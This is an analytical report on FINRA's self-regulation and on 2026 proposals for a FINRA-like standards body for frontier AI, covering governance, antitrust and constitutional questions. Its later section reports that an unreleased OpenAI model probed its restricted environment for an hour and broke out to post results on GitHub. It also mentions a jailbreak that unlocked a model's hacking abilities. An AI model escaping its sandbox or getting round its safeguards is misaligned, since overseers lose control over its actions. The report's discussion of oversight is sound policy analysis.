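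Expulsion is a more realistic threat for small firms than for large ones. Expelling a brokerage with millions of customers would disrupt their accounts and perhaps the markets, so a large firm can expect to pay a fine and keep operating after misconduct that might close a small one. FINRA would face the same problem if taxes funded it.

*The SEC and the Financial Industry* (Gadinis 2012) supports this reading. It compared the SEC's cases against large and small brokerages in the years before the financial crisis. Large firms and their employees fared better, and the SEC was less likely to bar individuals who worked for them. The SEC does not depend on those firms' membership fees. Large firms may have fared better because they can afford better lawyers, because their misconduct is spread among more people or because officials hope to work for them.

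FINRA replies that it bases penalties on the facts of each case and never on revenue targets. In 2022 it revised its sanction guidelines to recommend higher fines for mid-size and large firms than for small ones. According to Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*, FINRA now seems open to giving firms more information during investigations and to giving credit for cooperation more easily. Any firm could take advantage of these changes, but those with large legal departments may benefit most.

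The evidence does not establish that FINRA favours its biggest payers. A proper test would compare penalties for similar violations at firms of different sizes and include the cases FINRA investigated and dropped. Outsiders cannot see the dropped cases, which matter because in 1996 the SEC found much of the NASD's bias in its decisions not to bring charges.

### Captured, or accountable to nobody

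PIABA and its allies regard FINRA as an industry body that protects its members. Stoltmann, then PIABA's president, and Edwards, a law professor, argued in *FINRA Governance Review* that FINRA calls itself independent while its governance gives the industry substantial control. PIABA (2026) asks Congress for legislation that would shrink the board, guarantee a public majority and have public officials choose the governors.

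Hester Peirce, who later served as an SEC commissioner, argued in a 2015 paper that FINRA was no longer a self-regulator, because the industry had lost control of it, but had not become a government agency either. FINRA writes binding rules and can bar people from the securities industry, but the president does not appoint its head, Congress does not vote on its budget and the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to it. PIABA quotes her remark that FINRA lacks mechanisms like those that hold government regulators "accountable to Congress, the president, and the public".

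The two criticisms lead to different reforms, even though PIABA borrows from Peirce. Someone who believes FINRA is captured would add public governors. Peirce argues that public governors do not solve the problem unless somebody outside FINRA can hold them to account, and that industry members may even lose the control that justified calling it self-regulation. The November 2026 proposal would partly answer Peirce's complaint by giving members more control, but it would make the public's position worse.

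Peirce's diagnosis fits the evidence better. FINRA examines its members often, fines some of the powerful ones and charges large firms most of its costs. A wholly captured body would not behave this way. FINRA's weak handling of Stanford, repeat offenders and unpaid awards looks more like the result of having few outsiders who can force it to act quickly. The SEC is one of them, but it uses that power sparingly.

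### Alpine's challenge

Alpine Securities, a small Utah firm that processes trades for other brokers, has challenged FINRA's right to expel member firms, its strongest penalty. In 2022 a FINRA hearing panel found that Alpine had taken customers' money through improper charges, including a $5,000 monthly account fee. The panel ordered Alpine's expulsion and told the firm to stop the improper charges. Alpine appealed within FINRA and sued in federal court. In 2023 FINRA's enforcement staff accused Alpine of thousands of violations of the order to stop and began an expedited case to expel the firm at once.

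Alpine made two main constitutional arguments. The first was that FINRA's hearing officers exercise government power, so the government must appoint them and be able to remove them. The second relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may let a private body help a federal agency only if the agency keeps the final say.

In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit accepted a narrow version of the second argument in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*. An expulsion in an expedited case took effect immediately, before the SEC had considered whether it was justified. Alpine would probably go out of business before the SEC ruled, so winning there later would be worth little. The court concluded that Alpine was likely to succeed on this point and barred FINRA from enforcing an expulsion until the SEC reviewed it or the time to ask for review ran out.

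The majority let the disciplinary hearing go ahead. It refused an injunction based on the first argument because Alpine had not shown that the hearing itself would cause the irreparable harm that an injunction requires. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the proceeding because he thought FINRA was exercising executive power without the president's supervision. The ruling was preliminary and left FINRA's ordinary powers to examine and fine firms intact. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025, so the limited injunction stood and Alpine's remaining claims stayed with the trial court.

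The decision slows FINRA down. A firm that is harming customers can now argue that it should stay open while the SEC considers its case, although FINRA can still seek other restrictions and the SEC can act itself. In exchange, a firm that asks for review cannot be put out of business until a public agency approves.

FINRA also faces a newer legal challenge over jury trials. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that people whom the SEC accuses of fraud are entitled to a jury trial if the agency seeks civil penalties. On 16 June 2026 the Sixth Circuit appeals court rejected firm owner Eric Smith's argument that FINRA had no power over him because he never registered with it. InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) reports that the judges nevertheless raised doubts about whether the SEC and FINRA can decide such cases without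 a jury. If a later court ruled that they can't, FINRA could lose the power to impose some of its fines through its own hearings.

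## From the Frontier Model Forum to a planned AI standards authority, 2023 to 2026

Several AI companies now want a body like FINRA for their industry. Until 2026, the main organization they had funded together was a trade association, the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic announced it on 26 July 2023, the same month they and three other companies made voluntary safety promises to the White House. The founders said they would set up an advisory board, write a charter and consider admitting other companies.

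Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, asked Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, what to expect from the Frontier Model Forum. Fagan thought lawmakers would need the companies' technical knowledge because regulators would always be behind. He said it was up to lawmakers to make sure this help didn't lead to lax rules.

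Members pay for the forum, which Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In October 2023 the founders and several philanthropic donors created a fund of more than $10 million for outside research on AI safety. In 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. INPO runs a similar exchange of warnings, but its inspectors check whether a plant has acted on them. The forum has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone, and a company that left could continue selling its models.

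### The government steps in

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to give the government early access to their most capable models. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had planned to sign on 21 May. He rejected that draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

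President Trump's executive order on AI created a voluntary process in which companies would show a model to the government up to 30 days before its wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to design the process. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, by the law firm McDermott, adds that they had to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be for the process to cover it. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

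Ten days later, on 12 June, the government issued Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details. It believed officials were worried about a single jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The administration accused the company of recklessness.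 According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

Anthropic then trained new filters to block the techniques Amazon had reported, which suggests that the workaround mattered, or at least that fixing it was easier than winning the argument. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the filters. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic said they would stop the techniques 99.9 percent of the time but also flag more harmless requests from programmers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day.

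OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment. It agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, then released the model to the public in July after negotiations and tests with the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

### Why the companies wanted a standing body

Anthropic had already done much of what a voluntary system would involve. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, it worked with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together with its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. The American government still acted after the launch, and no published rule specified what evidence the company needed to get its models back or how long a decision would take.

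A standing body could publish its tests in advance, apply them to every company and give an answer before customers came to depend on a model. It could also settle beforehand how to judge a jailbreak. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give federal officials its frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reports that it also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity and a shared response plan.

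Chris Fall resigned in July as head of CAISI, the government's own AI testing centre, after about three months. The administration had earlier replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that some believed the centre had lost influence as departments fought over who should lead on AI.

The securities dealers of 1938 accepted the NASD because they feared detailed regulation by a much larger SEC. Anthropic and OpenAI had a somewhat different reason to want a regulator, having just experienced intervention without settled rules. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already spent months promoting the idea to officials and rival companies before the events of June. The crackdown on Anthropic, which he told Axios had been "a bit of a wake-up call", probably made his audience more receptive.

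### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called on the United States to create a standards body modelled on FINRA. He described a process that would become stricter over time:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. A model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "frontier-class", and the organisation that built it becomes a "frontier lab".
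2. The lab voluntarily shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests it, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories on matters of national security.
4. After release, the lab and the body deal with any critical vulnerabilities that emerge.
5. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", passing them becomes a condition of deploying a frontier model in the American market.

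The tests would check for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and other high-risk fields. Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could also check for deception and attempts to get around safety controls. At first the body would consult the labs when developing its tests. Later it would write some of its own and keep them secret, because a lab that knows the questions can train a model to do well on them without making it safer. Hassabis suggested updating the tests about once a quarter to start with.

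He also wanted frontier labs to publish technical details of their models, guard against hackers, vet important staff and spend enough on safety research. The framework could cover models from any country, including open models, which anyone can download and run. Less capable models would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need world-class specialists and a lot of computing power. He did not propose a budget or say how to divide the cost. His essay proposes a board with independent experts and open-source representatives but does not say how many. He told Axios that he wanted a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, to serve alongside people from industry and government. Less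 than four months later, FINRA, the model for his proposal, asked the SEC for permission to end the public majority on its own board.

Other technology leaders welcomed the plan. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", Elon Musk thought it a good starting point, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Even Sacks, who has generally opposed anything like licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

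The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was more critical. He understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Hassabis's essay does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If the labs had a say, they could delay the change by disputing the tests. The phrase "up to 30 days" also sets no minimum, so a lab could comply by handing over a model a few days before launch.

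A larger gap is that the process begins shortly before release, while some dangers arise earlier. In July OpenAI described an unreleased model it had been testing internally without access to the wider internet. The model had received conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment, one of which was to use GitHub. It spent an hour finding weaknesses in its restricted environment, then used them to reach GitHub and post the results. A body that saw models only in the last month before launch would have had no part in preventing this. Kahn describes the incident in the same edition of his newsletter as Hassabis's plan.

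Critics also questioned the choice of FINRA as a model. Kahn cites a study in which SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, examined FINRA's rule for firms with many problem brokers. FINRA restricted no firms in the rule's first year, although SLCG counted at least 13 that it thought qualified. SLCG had only public information, and the rule allowed firms to contest the result, so some of the 13 may have had a good defence.

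### How the other plans differed

Google had published a plan, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), in June. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares Hassabis's proposal with those of Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A fifth plan came from the Treasury, according to a Bloomberg article that Claims Journal republished as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

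| Plan | Main precedent | Who would have the final say | Power over a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | FINRA and similar bodies | A federal agency with a veto | At first, the developer vouches for its own compliance |
| Hassabis | FINRA | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Voluntary tests, compulsory later |
| Amodei | Federal Aviation Administration | A federal agency | The agency could block a release from the start |
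| Altman | International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led international forum | Loss of access to frontier models and markets |
| Treasury | FINRA | A body reporting to the SEC | Not settled |

Google called its body a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it, and its board would include independent directors and industry representatives. The organisation could pay market salaries, which is difficult for government agencies, and its staff could get security clearances.

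Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. At first, a model might count if its training took more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Google itself thinks this is a poor measure of risk, because it would include a model trained with twice that amount even if the model were useless for attacking computers, and exclude a better-designed model trained with slightly less. Google therefore wanted the government's standards institute or the new body to promptly replace the threshold with a test of what a model can do.

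Hassabis proposed testing models, but his own company's paper proposed starting with audits of whether developers followed their safety frameworks. Each developer would publish its own framework, describing the risks it watches for and how it will respond to them, and a professional audit firm would check compliance once a year. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would also attest to the FARO that it had kept to its framework and tested the model properly. Audits of the models themselves would begin only after the FARO had adopted technical standards.

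This is close to what the American Chemistry Council required of its members from 2005 and has the same weakness. A developer with a lenient framework could pass as easily as one with a strict one. Auditors would work from predefined sets of documents, which would protect trade secrets but limit what auditors could discover. Before the auditor finished the report, companies could respond to the findings and offer a plan to correct them. The report would then go to the FARO in confidence. Google argues that publishing security weaknesses would help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold technical details, but a weaker one for withholding a company's overall result.

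Amodei wanted the government itself to make the decision. Anthropic repeated this position even while objecting to the June directive, saying the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it used a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A government agency with this power would not depend on the largest developers for its income, but it would need an act of Congress, and the White House did not want anything resembling a licensing system.

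Altman's forum would certify countries as well as companies. A country that refused to meet the standards could lose access to the best American models, so the plan relies on the threat of exclusion, as FINRA does. That threat would be weaker if the country could get similar models elsewhere, and in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American systems.

### The Treasury plan stalls

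Claims Journal reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the discussions, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent body to vet AI models and report to the SEC. The plan was then with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Trump had not yet reviewed it. Wall Street firms, worried about AI-assisted hacking, would help set the safety standards along with Silicon Valley. Nobody had settled how to fund the body or which tests it would use, and the SEC's exact role was unclear.

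Kahn's claim that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and supervise them is overstated. Google also cites the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry-funded body that works under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The SEC has long experience of supervising private regulators, but it has no particular expertise in biological weapons or hacking.

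By September the effort had stalled. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology publication The Information, says the White House had drafted an executive order on a public-private regulator. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the idea. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to a lack of support within the administration. Both explanations could be true, since the executives' opposition to the administration's plan would have strengthened the sceptics within it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

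### The companies' own authority

On 12 September Amodei called for AI developers to slow down and coordinate on testing and auditing. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had begun discussing a joint body before then. On 15 September OpenAI publicly confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, had just accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel".

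On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the first detailed account. The companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had tentatively chosen the name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. 李 lists four planned tasks:

- supporting tests by outside organisations before a model's release
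- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- deciding who is qualified to audit models and the companies that build them

The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. They wanted tests in addition to CAISI's, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

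Membership was also undecided. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. If SAFA began with only its three founders, its members would be willing participants, but it would leave out Meta, whose chief executive had opposed the government's version.

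The working group had discussed several people for its senior posts, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI who also sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

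Some of these people had not heard from the group and may not have known they were under consideration. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. A prominent leader with Republican connections might help SAFA in Washington, but the board's independence would matter more. The September reports do not describe how the companies would choose board members or whether outsiders would hold a majority.

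They also give no budget or formula for dues. Hassabis had expected industry to provide most of the money for a government-supervised body, so the founders are the obvious source of funding for a body without government supervision. If the three split the cost equally, each would supply a third of SAFA's income, a larger share than Constellation's plants probably provide at INPO and far larger than any one firm's share at FINRA. Losing a founder would then be very hard for SAFA, and the SEC worried about this kind of dependence in 2004.

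### How far the plan resembles FINRA

Stan reports that the companies based their plan on FINRA but had not set out any enforcement powers. SAFA, as described in September, also lacked FINRA's compulsory membership and a supervising agency like the SEC. In those respects it was closer to Responsible Care, although its founders hoped to include qualified outside auditors from the beginning. The chemical industry took more than fifteen years to require them.

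Going ahead without the government also means giving up an official answer about whether a company can release a model. Hassabis's compulsory tests would eventually have provided that answer, which was part of a standing body's appeal in July. SAFA could tell Anthropic that a model met its standards, but the Commerce Department could still impose export controls the next day. Officials would have no obligation to hold back because of a good result from SAFA, though it might persuade them to, particularly if CAISI had helped with the tests.

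The case for starting anyway is that the industry could develop tests and train auditors while policymakers in Washington argued, and a later law could use both. But one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to respond to public concern without solving the underlying problem. The forum's history partly supports that view, since three of its four founders were now planning another body to do the testing and auditing that the forum had never had the power to demand.

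### What is confirmed

OpenAI's statement of 15 September confirms that the three companies were working on a standards body. Hassabis's essay and Google's paper are also public, but they describe bodies under federal oversight. SAFA's name, its duties, the candidates for its posts, the hoped-for launch and the decision to do without the government all come only from The Information's unnamed sources. Other outlets took these details from the same report, so their coverage is not independent confirmation.

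Detailed public information about SAFA stops at the end of September 2026. At that point it was still a plan, with no chief executive, settled membership or published rules.

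## Whether an AI body could lawfully bind its members

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can publish safety standards together, and each can promise to follow them, without anyone's permission. Legal problems arise if they try to enforce those promises against one another or impose the standards on companies that never agreed to them. American antitrust law limits what competitors may agree among themselves. Congress could lift that limit by statute, but the Constitution restricts how much power it can give a private body.

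### What rivals may agree on

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company harmed by one can sue for three times its losses. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, whatever the reasons for them. They judge most joint standards more leniently, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. OpenAI can decide alone to hold back a model that fails one of SAFA's tests, but if the three founders agree that none of them will release such a model, they are jointly restricting what customers can buy.

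A safety argument might not make that agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful, and Congress had already decided otherwise.

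This is awkward for frontier AI, where the usual argument for joint action is that competition makes developers careless. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) argues that a company that spends longer on safety releases its models later and loses customers and investors. He cites Anthropic's decision to drop a safety commitment because it saw rivals "blazing ahead". SAFA's founders would have a stronger case if they argued that common tests help customers compare models. Hassabis's idea that a standards body could coordinate a slowdown would be much harder to defend without a statute.

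Refusing to deal with outsiders is also risky. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that the American Gas Association had denied its burner a seal of approval after tests its competitors influenced, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for the burner. The Supreme Court allowed the lawsuit to proceed. If cloud companies agreed to deny computing power to any developer without SAFA's approval, the developer could sue on similar grounds.

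SAFA itself could also be liable. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers responsible for what volunteers had done in its name. An executive at a leading maker of boiler safety devices had helped draft a letter from the society suggesting that a rival's device was unsafe, and his company's salesmen used the letter against the rival. SAFA would face the same risk if it borrowed staff from its founders to judge other companies' models.

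### Protection for standards bodies

Congress gave standards bodies some antitrust protection in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must apply the more lenient test to their standards work, and a body that has notified the antitrust authorities owes only actual damages if found liable. The body must develop voluntary standards through an open process that balances different interests and allows appeals. Three companies writing standards for an industry that includes Meta and many smaller developers might not qualify. The act also excludes participating companies from its protection, so SAFA's founders could still owe triple damages.

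In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2026) thinks AI needs further limits. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks existing law can deal with dangerous AI products. Hovenkamp objects that relying on existing law would mean acting after the harm is done. If that were enough, he argues, it would be hard to explain why so many organisations write standards in advance for everything from building materials to electronics.

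An exemption from antitrust law for AI companies would probably have to come with government supervision. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut their private telephone and teletype connections with two Texas dealers without telling the dealers why. The securities laws did not protect the exchange, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's order. In 1975 the Court shielded the NASD from an antitrust suit over restrictions on mutual fund sales because the SEC closely supervised that area.

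A sensible exemption for AI would therefore cover safety rules that a public agency had approved and exclude agreements on prices or on who serves which customers. It would also need to specify whether companies could agree to delay a release, since safety and competition conflict most clearly there.

Thomas suggests a stopgap in a later article. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. Federal agencies could then limit their AI purchases to companies that followed the resulting standards. This would put pressure on companies that want government contracts to join, but other developers could still refuse.

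### What Congress can hand to a private body

If Congress made membership in an AI body compulsory, courts would ask whether the members or the government had the final say over its rules. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of two thirds of the country's coal set working hours for every mine if representatives of most miners agreed. The justices objected to giving companies power over competitors who had not consented. In 1940 the Court upheld a revised law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, change or reject them.

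The private nondelegation doctrine, which Alpine used against FINRA, rests on this distinction. Courts still disagree about how much control the public agency must keep. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law creating a private authority for horse racing, because the FTC could check the authority's rules against the statute but not rewrite them. Congress then gave the FTC power to change the rules. In 2024 the same court accepted the amended rule-making system but rejected the authority's power to enforce its rules. In 2025 the Supreme Court told the appeals court to reconsider.

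Kevin Frazier, a researcher at the University of Texas School of Law, applies this history to AI in *Move Fast and Delegate Things*. He accepts much of the case for using private experts. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he thinks the government knows less than the developers, regulates too slowly and may act arbitrarily. He also thinks other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than one run solely by the American government. But he considers the argument incomplete because audited self-regulation has "recurring failure modes and constitutional barriers" that its advocates may not fully acknowledge.

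### The appointments objection

The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates against what it sees as excessive regulation, objects more broadly. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, its lawyer Zac Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional, so Congress cannot use it as a model. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president to appoint senior federal officers with the Senate's consent, but Congress may let the president alone, a court or a department head appoint less senior ones. Morgan says FINRA's staff examine firms and enforce federal securities law, yet none of them was appointed in either of these ways. The foundation made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

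SEC review does not fully resolve Morgan's complaint, which is about who exercises power in the first place. The usual reply is that the clause applies to people who hold government office, and FINRA's employees work for a private corporation. Judge Walker was sympathetic to a related argument in Alpine's case, but the majority did not have to decide it.

Another reply is to leave the most coercive decisions to properly appointed government officials. A private body could then test models and recommend action, but an agency would decide whether to order a company to withdraw one. This would make Morgan's objection much weaker, though also make the body less like FINRA.

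Having the government appoint the body's board would create a different problem, because the board could lose the independence from politicians that makes a private body attractive. Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, as a private non-profit organisation, but the SEC appoints its members. In a 2010 Supreme Court case challenging the board, both sides agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes.

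### Thomas's design

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) contains the most detailed plan for a supervised body. Thomas published it in July in the law and national security publication *Lawfare*, three months after his first version appeared there.

Congress would require every developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations to join. The supervising agency would adjust this threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capabilities. Thomas would not let the members make these changes, because established companies could choose criteria that suited themselves. The agency could also designate a company that had structured itself to avoid the rules. Foreign developers would have to comply but would not get a vote, partly because their staff could not obtain the security clearances needed for sensitive tests.

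In April, Thomas proposed giving each member a seat on the board. By July he preferred elections, so that no company would automatically have its own governor, though he accepts that the founders might need guaranteed seats at first. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

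A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the existing independent ones, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Thomas wants governors the industry respects, but this rule gives the companies considerable power over who oversees them. On a board with four industry governors and six independent ones, two industry governors could block a candidate everyone else supported, because the other two would not be a majority of the four.

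The first independent governors could not be chosen this way, since there would be nobody to elect them. Thomas suggests that Congress could name them in the statute. If a court agreed with Morgan that the governors were federal officers, this would be unconstitutional, because Congress cannot appoint officers itself.

Each of the body's rules would need the supervisor's approval. The supervisor could also ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas combines two existing arrangements. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order its electricity reliability body to propose a standard, while the SEC can rewrite the rules of the bodies it supervises. He hopes the threat of government rules will push the companies to do more than the legal minimum. To prevent political interference, the supervisor could act only on subjects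 listed in the statute, would have to give reasons and could be taken to court.

Examiners, separate from the staff who design the tests, would audit developers' work from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. Even models used only internally would have to pass safety tests, which would address a gap in Hassabis's plan. If a company disputed a finding, the body would first try to agree on a remedy with it. The company could appeal a formal decision to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

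Under the April plan, the private body could suspend a model or, in extreme cases, bar a company from operating. In July, Thomas expected it to impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, and left suspensions and substantial fines mainly to the supervisor. This division fits the constitutional cases better, although Thomas explains it partly by the agency's limited budget.

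Thomas would put the supervisor in the Commerce Department and build it from CAISI's teams for testing models and coordinating with other agencies. It would not be independent of the White House. Thomas notes that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. He therefore relies on the private board for independence, because the president could not dismiss its members. Morgan objects to this because, if enforcing the rules for AI is executive power, people beyond the president's control should not be doing it.

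### A levy on computing power

In April, Thomas wanted developers to pay the body's fees. In July he proposed charging the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The body would set its own budget with the supervisor's approval, and the statute would fix a minimum and maximum levy as a percentage of spending on computing.

If providers sold $200 billion of computing a year, a 0.1 percent levy would raise $200 million. That would employ 200 engineers at Thomas's benchmark of $1 million each, if the body had no other costs. A developer that bought $20 billion of computing would bear about $20 million of the levy through its bills. That is a tenth of the total, while each of SAFA's founders would pay a third under an equal split. More importantly, the developer could not withhold its contribution after a bad test result unless it stopped buying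 computing.

The levy weakens a developer's hold over the budget, but it gives computing providers more reason to influence the body. A few companies dominate the computing business, including Google, which also builds frontier models, and Amazon and Microsoft, which have invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI. These companies could lobby over the levy's rate and its definition of computing, or try to influence the body through the developers they have backed.

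The body's income would also rise and fall with the industry it regulated. In the example, the body would lose $50 million if it delayed several large training projects and providers' sales fell by a quarter. The minimum rate would not prevent this, because it is a percentage of spending. Fixing the budget and adjusting the rate each year to cover it would remove most of the problem.

Congress would also have to decide how to treat developers that run their own data centres. If the levy applied only to sales, these developers would pay nothing on their own computing and gain an advantage over rivals that rent it. If the levy also covered internal use, that use would have to be valued. And unless the law separated AI from other computing, other cloud customers, such as hospitals storing records, would help pay for testing frontier models.

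The levy has a legal precedent. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a system in which telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private non-profit body calculates how much the fund will need, but the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision. Thomas's requirement that the supervisor approve the budget would likewise leave the final decision to the supervisor.

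### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would regulate frontier developers without creating a self-regulatory body. Its requirements increase with a company's size.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
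| Large | Over $50m | At least $1bn | Also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check compliance |
| Very large | Over $5bn | At least $10bn | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety practices are adequate |

All three tiers apply only to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The check on very large developers goes further than the audits in Google's plan or in Responsible Care, because a company could fail even if it had followed its own framework. The verifier would have to decide whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This judgement is hard to make consistently, and the bill leaves the methods to the verifiers and the Commerce Department.

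The department would license the verifiers, but each developer would choose and pay its own. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees this as a strength. He expects verifiers to compete for customers by being quick and competent, while the threat of losing their licences keeps them rigorous. But a developer might also prefer a verifier that asks fewer questions, and the department may not notice lenient work until something goes wrong.

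The bill has several safeguards against this. The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not suppress or soften it first. The department could order an extra assessment, and would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. GAO would report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. But the bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

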